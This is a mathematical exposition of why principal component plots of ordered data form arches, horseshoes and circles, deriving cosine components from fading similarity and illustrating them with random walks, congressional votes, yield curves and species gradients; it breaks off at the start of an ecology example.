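# Horseshoe and sinusoid artifacts in principal component projections

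## Principal component plots of ordered data and what makes a curve an artifact

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces data with many dimensions to a few, usually so that people can plot them. Ecologists, geneticists, neuroscientists and people who study neural networks routinely use it for a first look at their data. When the data have an order, such as sites along a lakeshore or moments in time, the points in a PCA plot very often fall along a smooth curve, such as an arch, a horseshoe, a near-circle or a looping figure. Some researchers have read such curves as findings about their particular data when the order alone would have produced them.

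A random walk with no preferred direction can form a smooth curve in a principal component plot. In *The purposeful drunkard*, Vaintrob plotted 250 positions of a walk that starts at the origin of a 500-dimensional space and adds an independent random step each time. On the first two principal components, the walk forms a smooth arch, moving steadily from left to right while going down and then back up. A 5-dimensional walk gives the scribble one would expect, which turns into a curve as the number of dimensions rises to 25, 100 and 500.

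### How PCA works

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each of $n$ items and one column for each of $d$ measurements. Principal component analysis first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the centred points have the greatest variance. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to PC1, PC3 is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to both, and so on. An item's score on a component is its coordinate along that direction, and a component's explained variance is its share of the total variance.

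The ecologist Michael Palmer gives an example in *Principal Components Analysis*, a page of his teaching website, using counts of three imaginary species at a set of sites. After he puts the species on a common scale, PC1 explains 63% of the variance, PC2 33% and PC3 4%. A two-dimensional plot of PC1 and PC2 therefore loses little, and PC3 can be ignored.

PCA loses no information if the analyst keeps all the components. *Ordination of samples by principal components analysis (PCA)*, a manual chapter from PRIMER-e, which makes statistical software for ecologists, describes the full procedure as simply a rotation of the original plot. The number of dimensions falls only when the analyst drops the later components.

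There is a second route to the scores, and it explains most of what follows. The Gram matrix is the $n \times n$ table of inner products between all pairs of centred items, $\hat X \hat X^T$, where $\hat X$ is the centred data. Suppose $u$ is an eigenvector of this table, scaled to length 1, with eigenvalue $\lambda$:

$$\hat X \hat X^T u = \lambda u .$$

Multiply both sides by $\hat X^T$ and the vector $v = \hat X^T u$ turns out to be an eigenvector of $\hat X^T \hat X$ with the same eigenvalue. That matrix is the covariance matrix up to a constant, so $v$ points along a principal component. Its length is $\sqrt\lambda$. Projecting the data onto it gives

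$$\frac{\hat X v}{\sqrt\lambda} = \frac{\hat X\hat X^T u}{\sqrt\lambda} = \sqrt\lambda\, u .$$

The scores on a component are an eigenvector of the Gram matrix multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue $\lambda$, and the fraction of variance explained is $\lambda$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) uses the Gram matrix because it is much easier to work with than the covariance matrix. For the training path of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, the covariance matrix would have about 25 million rows, while the Gram matrix of 1,000 snapshots has 1,000.

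The $d$ original measurements no longer appear in the calculation. Whatever the items are, the plot depends only on how similar each pair is.

Four points are enough to see a curve come out of this. Let a walker take three steps, each of length 1 and each perpendicular to the steps before it. (Random steps in a space of very many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so this is the random walk in miniature.) The Gram matrix of the four centred positions is

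$$\frac18\begin{pmatrix}7&1&-3&-5\\1&3&-1&-3\\-3&-1&3&1\\-5&-3&1&7\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvectors give these scores:

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | −0.85 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Position 2 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Position 3 | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Position 4 | 0.85 | 0.35 | −0.15 |
| Explained variance | 68% | 20% | 12% |

PC1 records progress from start to finish. PC2 separates the two middle positions from the two ends, and so the plot of PC1 against PC2 is a small cup. Yet there is nothing special about the middle of this path: every step has the same length and every corner is the same right angle. PC2 has to be uncorrelated with progress, and positions close together in the walk have to stay fairly close together in the plot. The smoothest pattern left over is one that goes down and comes back. (The exact pattern is a cosine, for reasons that the next section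 derives.)

A high share of explained variance does not rule out an artifact. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive a formula that puts 61% of the variance on PC1 and 15% on PC2 for a long random walk in very many dimensions. The first two components therefore capture about three quarters of the variance even though the data are only noise added up over time.

### The same plot from distances

Classical multidimensional scaling starts from a table of distances between items and looks for points on a page that reproduce them. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, set out the recipe. Square the distances to get a matrix $D_2$, then centre its rows and columns:

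$$S = -\tfrac12 H D_2 H, \qquad H = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T .$$

If the distances are Euclidean, $S$ is the Gram matrix of the centred points. Its eigenvectors, scaled by the square roots of their eigenvalues, are both the coordinates that classical scaling plots and the PCA scores, so the two methods give the same picture, except that one may be a mirror image of the other. Ecologists call classical scaling principal coordinates analysis, and PRIMER-e's *Other ordination methods* treats PCA as the special case in which the dissimilarity is Euclidean distance. Results about horseshoes in one method therefore apply to the other wherever the distances are Euclidean.

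Diaconis and colleagues applied the method to 2005 votes in the United States House of Representatives. They kept the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of the roll calls, and measured the distance between two members as roughly the share of 669 votes on which they disagreed. Before scaling, they replaced each distance $d$ with $1-e^{-d}$, which leaves small distances nearly unchanged and compresses large ones. The three-dimensional plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. PCA applied directly to the table of votes gave a similar picture.

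Their explanation needs only a left-right line. If legislators are evenly spaced along it and each bill divides the line at a random point, the share of bills on which two legislators disagree estimates the distance between them. Within a party, one such line produces one horseshoe. The order was also real, since members' positions along the curves mostly agreed with their ratings from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal advocacy group.

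Order alone is not quite enough to produce the curve. Diaconis and colleagues point out that if the analyst knew every distance along the line exactly, classical scaling would return the straight line. The curve appears when measured distance grows more slowly than separation in the order, so that each item looks about equally far from all the items well separated from it. The exponential transformation in their paper has this effect, as does a walk with perpendicular steps, where the distance between two positions is the square root of the number of steps between them. In the rest of the text, "predicted by order alone" means predicted by an order together with similarity that fades in this way. Smooth data easily meet this condition.

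### Arches, horseshoes and Lissajous curves

An arch is a plot in which PC2 is roughly a quadratic function of PC1 although the data vary along a single ordering. The direction in which it opens has no meaning because the sign of a component is arbitrary. In Palmer's glossary, "horseshoe" refers only to a more severe curve whose ends bend inward, so the extremes of the ordering look closer together than they are.

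His example uses samples from the shore of Boomer Lake, numbered from 1 at the wet end to 12 at the dry end. The outermost samples on PC1 are 3 and 10, so reading PC1 as the gradient from wet to dry would put the wrong samples at the ends. An arch is less misleading. *Detrended Correspondence Analysis*, on the same website, notes that samples keep their correct order in the arches produced by correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA for tables of counts.

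Psychologists call this pattern the Guttman effect. Diaconis and colleagues use "horseshoe" for both arches and horseshoes. They object to the common statement that PC2 is a quadratic function of PC1, because in their model PC1 turns back slightly near each end of the ordering, so PC2 is not a function of PC1. They also note that plotting a component that rises throughout against one with a single peak always gives a horseshoe, which is called an arch here.

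A Lissajous curve is the path of a point whose coordinates are all sinusoids of the same parameter, each with its own frequency. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that the random walk yields exactly these. At step $t$ of $n$, the score on component $k$ is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t/n)$, with a size that falls as $1/k$. Write $\theta = \pi t/n$ and call the size of the first component $A$. Then

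$$\text{PC1} = A\cos\theta, \qquad \text{PC2} = \tfrac{A}{2}\cos 2\theta = \frac{\text{PC1}^2}{A} - \frac{A}{2},$$

by the identity $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$. The drunkard's arch is thus a parabola, and it is also the Lissajous curve with frequencies in the ratio 1 to 2. PC1 against PC3 gives an S-shaped cubic.

Plotting PC2 against PC3 gives a loop that crosses itself at $\theta = \pi/6$ and $5\pi/6$, so the walker's positions one sixth and five sixths of the way through are plotted at the same point. Those positions are far apart in the full space, so a loop in the plot is not evidence that the process returned to an earlier position. A circle appears when both coordinates have the same frequency and are a quarter of a cycle apart. It arises from a closed ordering, such as the months, which returns to its start. Years and steps of a walk form an open ordering, with two ends.

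### Activations and feature manifolds

Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers for a given input, called its activations. The list is often thousands of numbers long, and it can be treated as one point in a space with that many dimensions. If a researcher feeds a language model the years 1900 to 1999 one at a time and records the activations of a single layer, the result is 100 points. These points may lie along a curve on which position corresponds to the year. Such a curve (or surface, for two variables) is a feature manifold. Nobody can view thousands of dimensions directly, and picking two by hand would be arbitrary, so researchers plot the first two or three principal components. They reason that the directions in which the activations vary most are the most likely to carry the information the network represents. They make the same kind of plot for one input's activations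 across layers and for a network's parameters during training. In each case the points have an order, and points next to each other in that order tend to be similar.

### Three readings of a curved plot

Suppose that the plot of the 100 years is an arch with its turning point near 1950. There are three things it could mean.

The network might represent the middle of the century in a special way. The activations would then have a special shape, meaning a bend, turning point or cycle that another ordered dataset would not have, and 1950 would need its own explanation.

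The arch could instead be an ordering curve. Neighbouring years have similar activations, the similarity fades as years get further apart, and PCA gives an arch for any data of that kind. The turning point is near 1950 because 1950 is the middle of the list. With a list from 1900 to 1959, it would be near 1930. The arch is still an accurate projection of the activations, which do lie in order along a curved path, but it shows nothing beyond that order and the fading similarity.

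The third possibility is that the network uses the ordering curve. A later layer might use a year's position along it to determine which of two events came first. The shape would then follow from order alone and also matter to how the network works. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output, because a plot of activations can't show whether the network uses the curve.

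People easily mistake a curve that only reflects the order of the data for a special shape. Vaintrob describes plots of activations across layers in which others read the arch as two separate behaviours, one that develops with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and returns to its baseline. A random walk produces the same picture without either behaviour. But dismissing every turning point as an artifact can also be a mistake. A commenter on Vaintrob's post argues that when a process really does develop in stages, the curve's turning points tend to line up with the midpoint of that development, even when this is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had only a partial proof and advised treating the idea with caution.

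The word "artifact" is misleading here because it suggests that PCA created the curve. PCA rotates the centred data, which preserves distances, and the analyst then drops the later components, which can only shorten them. In the four-position example, the first step has length 1 in the data and 0.87 in the plot. Dropping components can make distant points overlap, as in the self-crossing loop, but neither operation can bend a straight line, so the corners in the walker's path must already be in the data.

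Much of the literature uses "artifact" differently. Palmer calls the horseshoe itself an artifact, and Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on work in neuroscience, write of "hallucinated structure". Both are concerned with a real error. Smooth data yield oscillating components, and a reader who concludes that the data oscillate is wrong. Because the error is in the conclusion, this report uses "artifact" to mean the mistaken inference, in which a reader mistakes an ordering curve for a special shape.

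The horseshoe in the Boomer Lake plot is a correct projection of the plant counts, but a second ecological gradient inferred from PC2 would be an artifact. PC2 contrasts samples 6, 7 and 8 with samples 1, 2 and 9 to 12, and Palmer can find no biological reason for this contrast.

A curve also does not show what kind of order is behind it. In *Resemblance coefficients and the horseshoe effect in principal coordinates analysis*, Podani and Miklos (2002) found that species which each peak somewhere along a long gradient always produce an arch or horseshoe in the first two dimensions, but that some curved arrangements have other causes. Dyer and Kording illustrate a related ambiguity with a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and the outline of a dinosaur, which all have the same principal components.

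## Why similarity that fades with distance produces cosine components

The four-position walk in the previous section gave a small cup. The same calculation works for any number of positions and gives the exact curve.

Suppose a path visits the points $x_1,\dots,x_T$ in order, and each step has length 1 and is at right angles to every other step. Each step adds a new dimension, so the $T$ points span $T-1$ dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between $x_i$ and $x_j$ is the number of steps between them, $|i-j|$. The path has the same shape everywhere except at its two ends. A random walk in very many dimensions is almost a path of this kind.

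### From perpendicular steps to cosines

Put the points in the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $D$ be the matrix that takes a list of $T$ numbers to its $T-1$ successive differences. The rows of $DX$ are then the steps. They have length 1 and are perpendicular, so $DX(DX)^T$ is the identity matrix. Centring subtracts the same vector from every point and leaves the steps unchanged, so the Gram matrix $G=\hat X\hat X^T$ of the centred points satisfies

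$$DGD^T = I .$$

Multiply on the left by $D^T$ and on the right by $D$, and write $L$ for $D^TD$. This gives $LGL=L$. For five points,

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0&0\\-1&2&-1&0&0\\0&-1&2&-1&0\\0&0&-1&2&-1\\0&0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the Laplacian of a path graph, a row of points with a link between each pair of neighbours. Each diagonal entry is the number of links a point has, and each −1 corresponds to a link. Both $L$ and $G$ turn a list of equal numbers into zeros. On lists that sum to zero, $L$ has an inverse and $LGL=L$ reduces to $G=L^{-1}$, so $G$ is the pseudoinverse of $L$. The two matrices therefore share their eigenvectors, and each non-zero eigenvalue of $G$ is 1 divided by the matching eigenvalue of $L$.

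The inversion is the reason that smooth patterns come first. For any list $u$,

$$u^TLu=\sum_t (u_{t+1}-u_t)^2 ,$$

so an eigenvector of $L$ with a small eigenvalue is a list in which neighbours differ little. In $G$ the same list has a large eigenvalue. PC1 is the gentlest pattern that sums to zero, PC2 is the gentlest pattern uncorrelated with PC1, and the last component is a zigzag.

It remains to find the patterns. Away from the ends, $L$ takes $u_t$ to $2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}$. Try $u_t=\cos(\varphi(t-\tfrac12))$. Because $\cos(a-\varphi)+\cos(a+\varphi)=2\cos\varphi\cos a$, the result is

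$$(Lu)_t=(2-2\cos\varphi)\,u_t=4\sin^2(\varphi/2)\,u_t ,$$

and the cosine comes back multiplied by a constant, as an eigenvector must. At the first position $L$ gives $u_1-u_2$ instead, which agrees with the general rule if an imaginary $u_0$ has the same value as $u_1$. It does, since $\cos(-\varphi/2)=\cos(\varphi/2)$, and this is why the formula needs the $\tfrac12$. At the other end the rule needs $u_{T+1}=u_T$, which holds when $\varphi T$ is a whole multiple of $\pi$. So for $k=1,\dots,T-1$,

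$$u^{(k)}_t=\cos\frac{\pi k(t-\frac12)}{T},\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{1}{4\sin^2(\pi k/2T)} .$$

These $T-1$ different eigenvectors and the constant list, which centring removes, make up the full set. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* (2022), a worked tutorial on random walks, points out that the same mathematics describes a vibrating string. $L$ is a discrete version of the second derivative with its sign changed, and the possible waves depend on what happens at the ends of the string. A staircase corresponds to a string whose two ends slide freely.

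### Five positions, then very many

With $T=5$ the eigenvalues are 2.618, 0.724, 0.382 and 0.276. They add up to 4, in line with the general total of $(T^2-1)/6$ that *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* derives. Multiplying the cosines by $\sqrt{2\lambda_k/T}$ gives the scores:

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Position 2 | 0.60 | −0.17 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
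| Position 3 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Position 4 | −0.60 | −0.17 | 0.37 | −0.27 |
| Position 5 | −0.97 | 0.44 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Explained variance | 65% | 18% | 10% | 7% |

PC1 covers half a period of a cosine from the first position to the last, PC2 covers a full period, and PC3 covers one and a half.

For a long staircase, $\sin(\pi k/2T)$ is close to $\pi k/2T$ for the leading components. Their eigenvalues are then close to $T^2/\pi^2k^2$, and the total is close to $T^2/6$. The share of component $k$ tends to

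$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which accounts for the 61% and 15% of a long random walk and puts 7% on PC3. The limit arrives quickly, since five positions already give 65% and 18%.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reach the same shares despite an error in their derivation. They divide the eigenvalues by $n(n+1)/2$, the total for a walk of $n$ steps before centring, which is about three times too large and would put PC1 at 20%. They then rescale the shares to sum to 1, which corrects the error. *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* gives the correct total, but its final formula has $T+1$ where $T$ belongs.

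The parabola that a long random walk draws is exact for the staircase at every length. Write $\theta_t=\pi(t-\tfrac12)/T$, and let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sizes of the first two components. The same double-angle identity as before gives

$$\text{PC2}=\frac{2A_2}{A_1^2}\,\text{PC1}^2-A_2 .$$

In the five-position example this is $\text{PC2}=1.03\,\text{PC1}^2-0.54$, and the scores in the table satisfy it up to rounding.

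The later components are also polynomials in the first, because $\cos k\theta$ is a polynomial of degree $k$ in $\cos\theta$ (a Chebyshev polynomial). A point's PC1 score therefore determines all its other scores. Although $T-1$ components have non-zero variance, the data have only one variable, the position along the staircase. Psychologists have long known a version of this result. De Leeuw (2008), in *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, credits Guttman with showing in 1950 that correspondence analysis of a perfect scale gives a series of orthogonal polynomials. In a perfect scale, anyone who agrees with a strong statement also agrees with every weaker one.

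### Orderings that return to their start

Joining the last position to the first, as December joins January, gives every position two neighbours. Each row of the new Laplacian is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the start. A matrix with this property is called circulant.

Every circulant matrix has waves as its eigenvectors. Let $c_m$ be the entry for two items that are $m$ places apart around the circle, and let $\omega=e^{2\pi i/T}$, so that the list $\omega^{kt}$ is a wave that goes round $k$ times. Multiplying the matrix by this wave gives

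$$\sum_s c_{s-t}\,\omega^{ks}=\omega^{kt}\sum_m c_m\,\omega^{km},$$

which is the wave again, times a constant. The constant is the eigenvalue, and it is the discrete Fourier transform of the similarity function. The argument nowhere uses the particular form of $c_m$, so it covers any table of similarities that depend only on the distance around the circle.

When similarity is the same in both directions, the wave that goes round $k$ times clockwise has the same eigenvalue as the one that goes round $k$ times anticlockwise. Together they make a cosine and a sine with the same frequency and variance. PC1 and PC2 are therefore $A\cos(2\pi t/T)$ and $A\sin(2\pi t/T)$, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Any rotation of this pair fits equally well, so the position of January on the circle is arbitrary.

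For the closed staircase, the eigenvalues are $1/(4\sin^2(\pi k/T))$, each appearing twice, and each component's share of the variance tends to $3/(\pi^2k^2)$ as $T$ grows. A long closed ordering therefore has 30% of the variance on each of PC1 and PC2 and 8% on each of the next two components. With twelve positions, PC1 and PC2 have 31% each. The open staircase puts 61% on a single component that runs half a period, while the closed one splits the same 61% between two components that each run a full period.

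Circulant structure makes the components sinusoidal, and the Fourier transform of the similarity function determines their order. When similarity fades steadily with distance, as in the closed staircase, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first. If each item instead resembled the items two places away more than its immediate neighbours, the fastest wave could have the largest eigenvalue.

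The circulant case arises in physics when a simulation treats the last site of a lattice as a neighbour of the first, and every shifted copy of a configuration is as likely as the original. Park (2025), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, showed that the principal components of sampled configurations then approach Fourier waves as the number of samples grows. Each eigenvalue approaches the average squared strength of its wave in the samples. Park illustrated this with the contact process, in which particles spread to neighbouring sites and die, and with the Ising model of a magnet. The columns of the data matrix are the ordered sites and the rows are independent samples, so the sinusoids are the component directions and not the scores, but the algebra is the same.

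An ordering with two ends gives a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries depend only on $|i-j|$, with no wrapping around. If a large Toeplitz matrix is non-zero only in a narrow band around the diagonal, filling in its corners to make it circulant leaves its eigenvalues, taken as a whole, nearly the same. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein base their proof on this theorem, which they take from Gray.

The approximation is poorest for the slowest waves, which are the components people plot, because these waves span the whole ordering and so depend most on what happens at the ends. Joining the ends of a long staircase cuts the variance of PC1 from about $T^2/\pi^2$ to $T^2/4\pi^2$, a factor of four that does not shrink as $T$ grows. The circulant formula that Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein cite would give frequencies of $2\pi k/n$, each twice. Their result has $\pi k/n$, each once, which is correct for a walk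 with two ends, but the direct calculation with $\varphi T$ above is what justifies it. A footnote in *PCA of High Dimensional Trajectory* also treats the difference between open and closed walks as negligible when the walk is long, which is true for most of the eigenvalues but not the top few.

### Similarity that decays exponentially

On the staircase, distance keeps growing with separation. In many datasets it levels off, because items that are far enough apart already have nothing in common and can't become less alike. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling*, a 2024 demonstration from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, applies classical scaling to 41 evenly spaced points on a straight line. Once the distances approach a maximum, the line bends into a horseshoe, and a lower maximum bends it further.

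The standard model of such levelling off is the exponential kernel, in which the similarity of two items at positions $x$ and $y$ is

$$K(x,y)=e^{-|x-y|/\sigma}.$$

The reach $\sigma$ is the separation at which similarity falls to about 37% of its maximum. If $\sigma$ is much longer than the whole ordering, then $K\approx1-|x-y|/\sigma$, and squared distance is proportional to separation, as in the staircase.

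De Leeuw treats evenly spaced items, for which the table has entries $\rho^{|i-j|}$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. Its inverse is zero except on the diagonal and next to it, just like the Laplacian, so the cosine identity works again in the interior. Only the condition at the ends changes. Before centring, the eigenvectors are exact cosines and sines about the middle of the ordering, and the eigenvalues are

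$$\lambda_r=\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2-2\rho\cos\alpha_r},$$

where the frequencies $\alpha_r$ solve an equation that comes from the ends and has to be solved numerically. There is exactly one between $(r-1)\pi/(n+1)$ and $r\pi/(n+1)$ for each $r$ from 1 to $n$.

A more recent derivation includes the centring. To explain the geometry of word vectors in language models, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, solved the exponential kernel for many evenly spaced items on an ordering that they scale to run from −1 to 1. In a closed ordering, the components come in sine and cosine pairs with frequencies $\pi n$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$. In an open ordering, sines and cosines alternate. The first component is $\sin(k_1x)$ and the second is $\cos(k_2x)$ minus its mean, with

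$$k_1=\pi-\arctan(\sigma k_1),\qquad k_2=\pi+\arctan\frac{k_2}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k_2^2}.$$

In both cases the variance on a component with frequency $k$ is proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$. Solving these equations for several values of the reach gives the following picture of an open ordering:

| Reach of the similarity | Periods in PC1 | Periods in PC2 | Variance on PC1 | Variance on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
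| Far longer than the ordering | 0.50 | 1.00 | 61% | 15% |
| Equal to the ordering | 0.58 | 1.02 | 52% | 18% |
| One tenth of the ordering | 0.84 | 1.22 | 19% | 15% |
| One fortieth of the ordering | 0.95 | 1.36 | 5.1% | 5.0% |

As the reach shrinks, the leading variances become nearly equal, because $1/(1+\sigma^2k^2)$ is close to 1 for every component whose frequency is small compared with $1/\sigma$. In a closed ordering with a reach of one fortieth, PC1 and PC2 each explain 5.1% of the variance. No realistic sample could distinguish that from the 5.1% and 5.0% of the open ordering, so two leading components of equal variance are weak evidence for a cycle. The frequencies are better evidence, since both scores go through exactly one period in a closed ordering, whereas in the open ordering one goes through 0.95 periods and the other through 1.36.

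The curve also changes shape. On the staircase, PC1 runs steadily from one end to the other. With a shorter reach, PC1 covers more than half a period, so it turns back before the ends, and the arch becomes a horseshoe in Palmer's strict sense. With a reach of one fortieth, the first and last items are close to each other near the middle of the plot. The curve is then a nearly closed loop with a dent where its ends meet, even though the ordering is open.

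De Leeuw mentions a political example of such a loop, a 1967 study by De Gruijter in which a left-to-right horseshoe folds into an ellipse where the two extremes meet. The far left and the far right may have something in common, but short reach alone could produce the same fold if each party resembles its near neighbours and is about equally unlike all the others. To tell which explanation is right, one would have to check in the original dissimilarities whether the two extremes are more alike than either is to the centre.

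### Two parties, two horseshoes

The exponential kernel also produces the horseshoes in the House votes. Diaconis and colleagues model $n$ legislators as evenly spaced on a left-right line, here of length 1, and use the dissimilarity $1-e^{-d}$ in place of the squared distance in classical scaling. The Gram matrix is then half the centred exponential kernel, with a reach equal to the length of the line.

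They found the eigenvectors by letting $n$ grow until the matrix becomes a continuous function of two positions, solving the resulting integral equation, and then bounding the error for finite $n$, which shrinks as $1/n$. With $x$ as the position on the line, the two leading ones are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67(x-\tfrac12)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\cos\big(6.39(x-\tfrac12)\big)\ \text{minus its mean},$$

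with eigenvalues of about 0.07 and 0.02. Karkada and colleagues' equations give the same two frequencies when the reach equals the length of the ordering, as in the second row of the table above. The sine reaches its peak before the end of the line, so the outermost 7% of legislators at each end turn back slightly on PC1. This agrees with what the votes show, where the members with the most extreme records sit a little inside the tips of the curves.

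One line gives one horseshoe, and the House gave two. To explain the second, Diaconis and colleagues put two groups of $n$ legislators into the model. Within a group the dissimilarity is as before, and between groups it is 1 for every pair, as though all Democrats were equally far from all Republicans. With $x$ now standing for a member's position within the party, the three leading components are approximately:

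| | One party | The other party | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | $\cos(1.3(x-\tfrac12))$ | $-\cos(1.3(x-\tfrac12))$ | 0.37 |
| PC2 | $\sin(3.67(x-\tfrac12))$ | 0 | 0.069 |
| PC3 | 0 | $\sin(3.67(x-\tfrac12))$ | 0.069 |

PC1 separates the parties, but it also varies a little within each one, from 1 in the middle of the party's line to about 0.8 at its ends. Because of this variation, one party forms an arch when PC1 is plotted against PC2. The other party scores zero on PC2 and forms its own arch in the plane of PC1 and PC3. The three-dimensional plot therefore contains two arches in planes at right angles to each other.

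A single group cannot show the $\cos(1.3(x-\tfrac12))$ pattern in this way, because the pattern is positive everywhere and centring removes most of it. When there are two groups, the pattern has opposite signs in them and already sums to zero, so centring does not remove it.

The votes fit this model fairly well. The three leading eigenvalues were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, so the second and third are close to each other and far below the first, as in the table. The first is about 17 times the second, compared with about 5 times in the model. Part of that gap may arise because Diaconis and colleagues squared the dissimilarities before centring for the votes but not for the model. Votes from 2004 gave the same pattern as those from 2005. De Leeuw reports that he and Mair found two horseshoes, one for each party, in votes from the United States Senate.

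Some of the agreement comes from how Diaconis and colleagues ordered the legislators, who have no order in the raw data. The researchers split the House by the sign of PC1, then sorted one party by its PC2 score and the other by its PC3 score. Sorting this way guarantees that each component rises smoothly within the party it was used to sort. It does not guarantee that each party scores near zero on the other's component, or that the raw disagreement between the member at one end and everyone else grows along the order, but both were true in the data.

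The ratings from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), which come from outside the plot, also show where the one-line model fails. Mary Bono of California and Gil Gutknecht of Minnesota, both Republicans, were each rated 15% because they took the liberal side on 3 of the 20 votes that ADA counted, but they never did so on the same vote. The scaling placed them far apart, at ranks 248 and 373 of 401. A single left-to-right line cannot represent two moderately liberal groups of Republicans who disagree with each other. Both groups still lie on the party's horseshoe, so a clean curve does not prove that one ordering explains everything in the data.

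### Arches without exact sinusoids

The formulas so far assume equal spacing and a similarity that depends only on separation. Real data rarely satisfy either condition, but arches still appear. A theorem by Gantmacher and Krein, which De Leeuw applies to horseshoes, explains much of this. It gives the number of times each component changes sign, whether or not the component is a cosine.

The condition is total positivity. Pick any number of rows of a matrix, and the same number of columns, and take the determinant of the smaller table where they cross. Such a determinant is a minor. A matrix is totally positive if every minor is positive. For two rows $i<j$ and two columns $k<l$, the condition is

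$$K_{ik}K_{jl}>K_{il}K_{jk},$$

so matching the earlier row with the earlier column and the later with the later gives a larger product than matching them crosswise. This is a precise way of stating that the items have an order and that similarity fades along it.

For a symmetric matrix of this kind, the eigenvalues are all positive and all different, and the eigenvector with the $k$-th largest eigenvalue changes sign exactly $k-1$ times. The sign changes of one eigenvector fall between those of the next. The theorem also holds under the slightly weaker condition that no minor is negative and some power of the matrix is totally positive. De Leeuw's main example, the matrix with entries $\rho^{|i-j|}$, needs this weaker condition. He describes all its minors as positive, but the minor from rows 1 and 2 and columns 2 and 3 is $\rho\cdot\rho-\rho^2\cdot1=0$.

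The points no longer need to be equally spaced. De Leeuw notes that the Gaussian similarity $e^{-(x_i-x_j)^2}$ is totally positive wherever the points lie along the line. The theorem does not cover closed orderings, because their eigenvalues come in equal pairs.

PCA centres the data, which destroys total positivity, even for 2×2 minors. De Leeuw recovers the result for equally spaced items. Reversing the order of the items then leaves the similarity table unchanged, and centring preserves that symmetry. Each component is therefore either symmetric or antisymmetric about the middle of the ordering. An antisymmetric component sums to zero before centring, so centring doesn't change it or its eigenvalue. As a result, PC1 is antisymmetric with one sign change and PC2 is symmetric, and together they make an arch or a horseshoe.

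Without equal spacing this argument fails, but the staircase supplies another. Let its steps stay perpendicular and give step $t$ any length $\ell_t$. The Gram matrix is then the pseudoinverse of a Laplacian in which link $t$ has weight $1/\ell_t^2$. Adding up the first $t$ rows of the eigenvector equation gives

$$u_t-u_{t+1}=\frac{\ell_t^2}{\lambda}\,(u_1+u_2+\dots+u_t).$$

Gantmacher and Krein's count also applies to tridiagonal matrices like this Laplacian. It gives the constant eigenvector no sign changes, PC1 one and PC2 two. Suppose PC1 starts negative and ends positive. Its entries sum to zero, so every partial sum before the end is negative, and by the equation PC1 rises at every step. The partial sums of PC2 change sign once, so PC2 turns exactly once. A staircase with steps of any length therefore gives an arch in which PC1 keeps the items in their true order, though the turning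 point may not be at the middle item.

Diaconis and colleagues' remark about a rising PC1 and a single-peaked PC2 is therefore correct for staircases. It fails for their exponential kernel because the theorem limits the number of sign changes but not the number of turning points.

The same mathematics applies to interest rates. When economists apply PCA to the rates on government debt of different maturities, the first three components are usually level, which moves all rates in the same direction; slope, which moves short and long rates in opposite directions; and curvature, which moves the middle against both ends. Economists often treat these as the three forces that drive the market. The components have zero, one and two sign changes, as the theorem requires when the covariance matrix of the rates, ordered by maturity, is totally positive. The level component remains because the analyst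 subtracts each maturity's average over time, not the average over maturities on each day.

Lord and Pelsser (2004), in *Level-slope-curvature*, used theorems on total positivity to ask whether the three factors are real or an artefact. Forzani and Tolmasky, in *On the level-slope-curvature effect in yield curves and eventual total positivity*, connect the pattern to the weaker condition on powers of the matrix. Level, slope and curvature appear in any market where rates of nearby maturities move together in a way that meets either condition, so finding them is not evidence of three separate economic forces.

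## Arches from species turnover along an environmental gradient

Ecologists who survey vegetation, birds or microbes record their results in a table with a row for each site and a column for each species. Each cell holds a count, or 1 for present and 0 for absent. Ecologists then use *ordination*, which arranges sites along a few axes so that similar sites lie close together. They hope the axes correspond to something in the environment, such as moisture or acidity. David Goodall was applying PCA to vegetation for this purpose in the 1950s.

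Most species live in a limited range of conditions and are commonest somewhere inside it. In a standard model, which ter Braak and Prentice (1988) set out in *A Theory of Gradient Analysis*, the abundance $y$ of a species at position $x$ on a gradient follows a bell curve,

$$\log y = a-\frac{(x-u)^2}{2t^2},$$

where $u$ is the species' optimum, $t$ is its tolerance (the width of the curve) and $a$ sets the height of the peak. Each species appears and disappears again within about four tolerances. On a short stretch of the gradient, abundances rise or fall in nearly straight lines and PCA describes them well. A long stretch contains whole bell curves side by side, and sites at its two ends have no species in common.

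### A moving band of species

In a simple example, seven sites along a shore have three species each. From one site to the next, a new species replaces one of the three.

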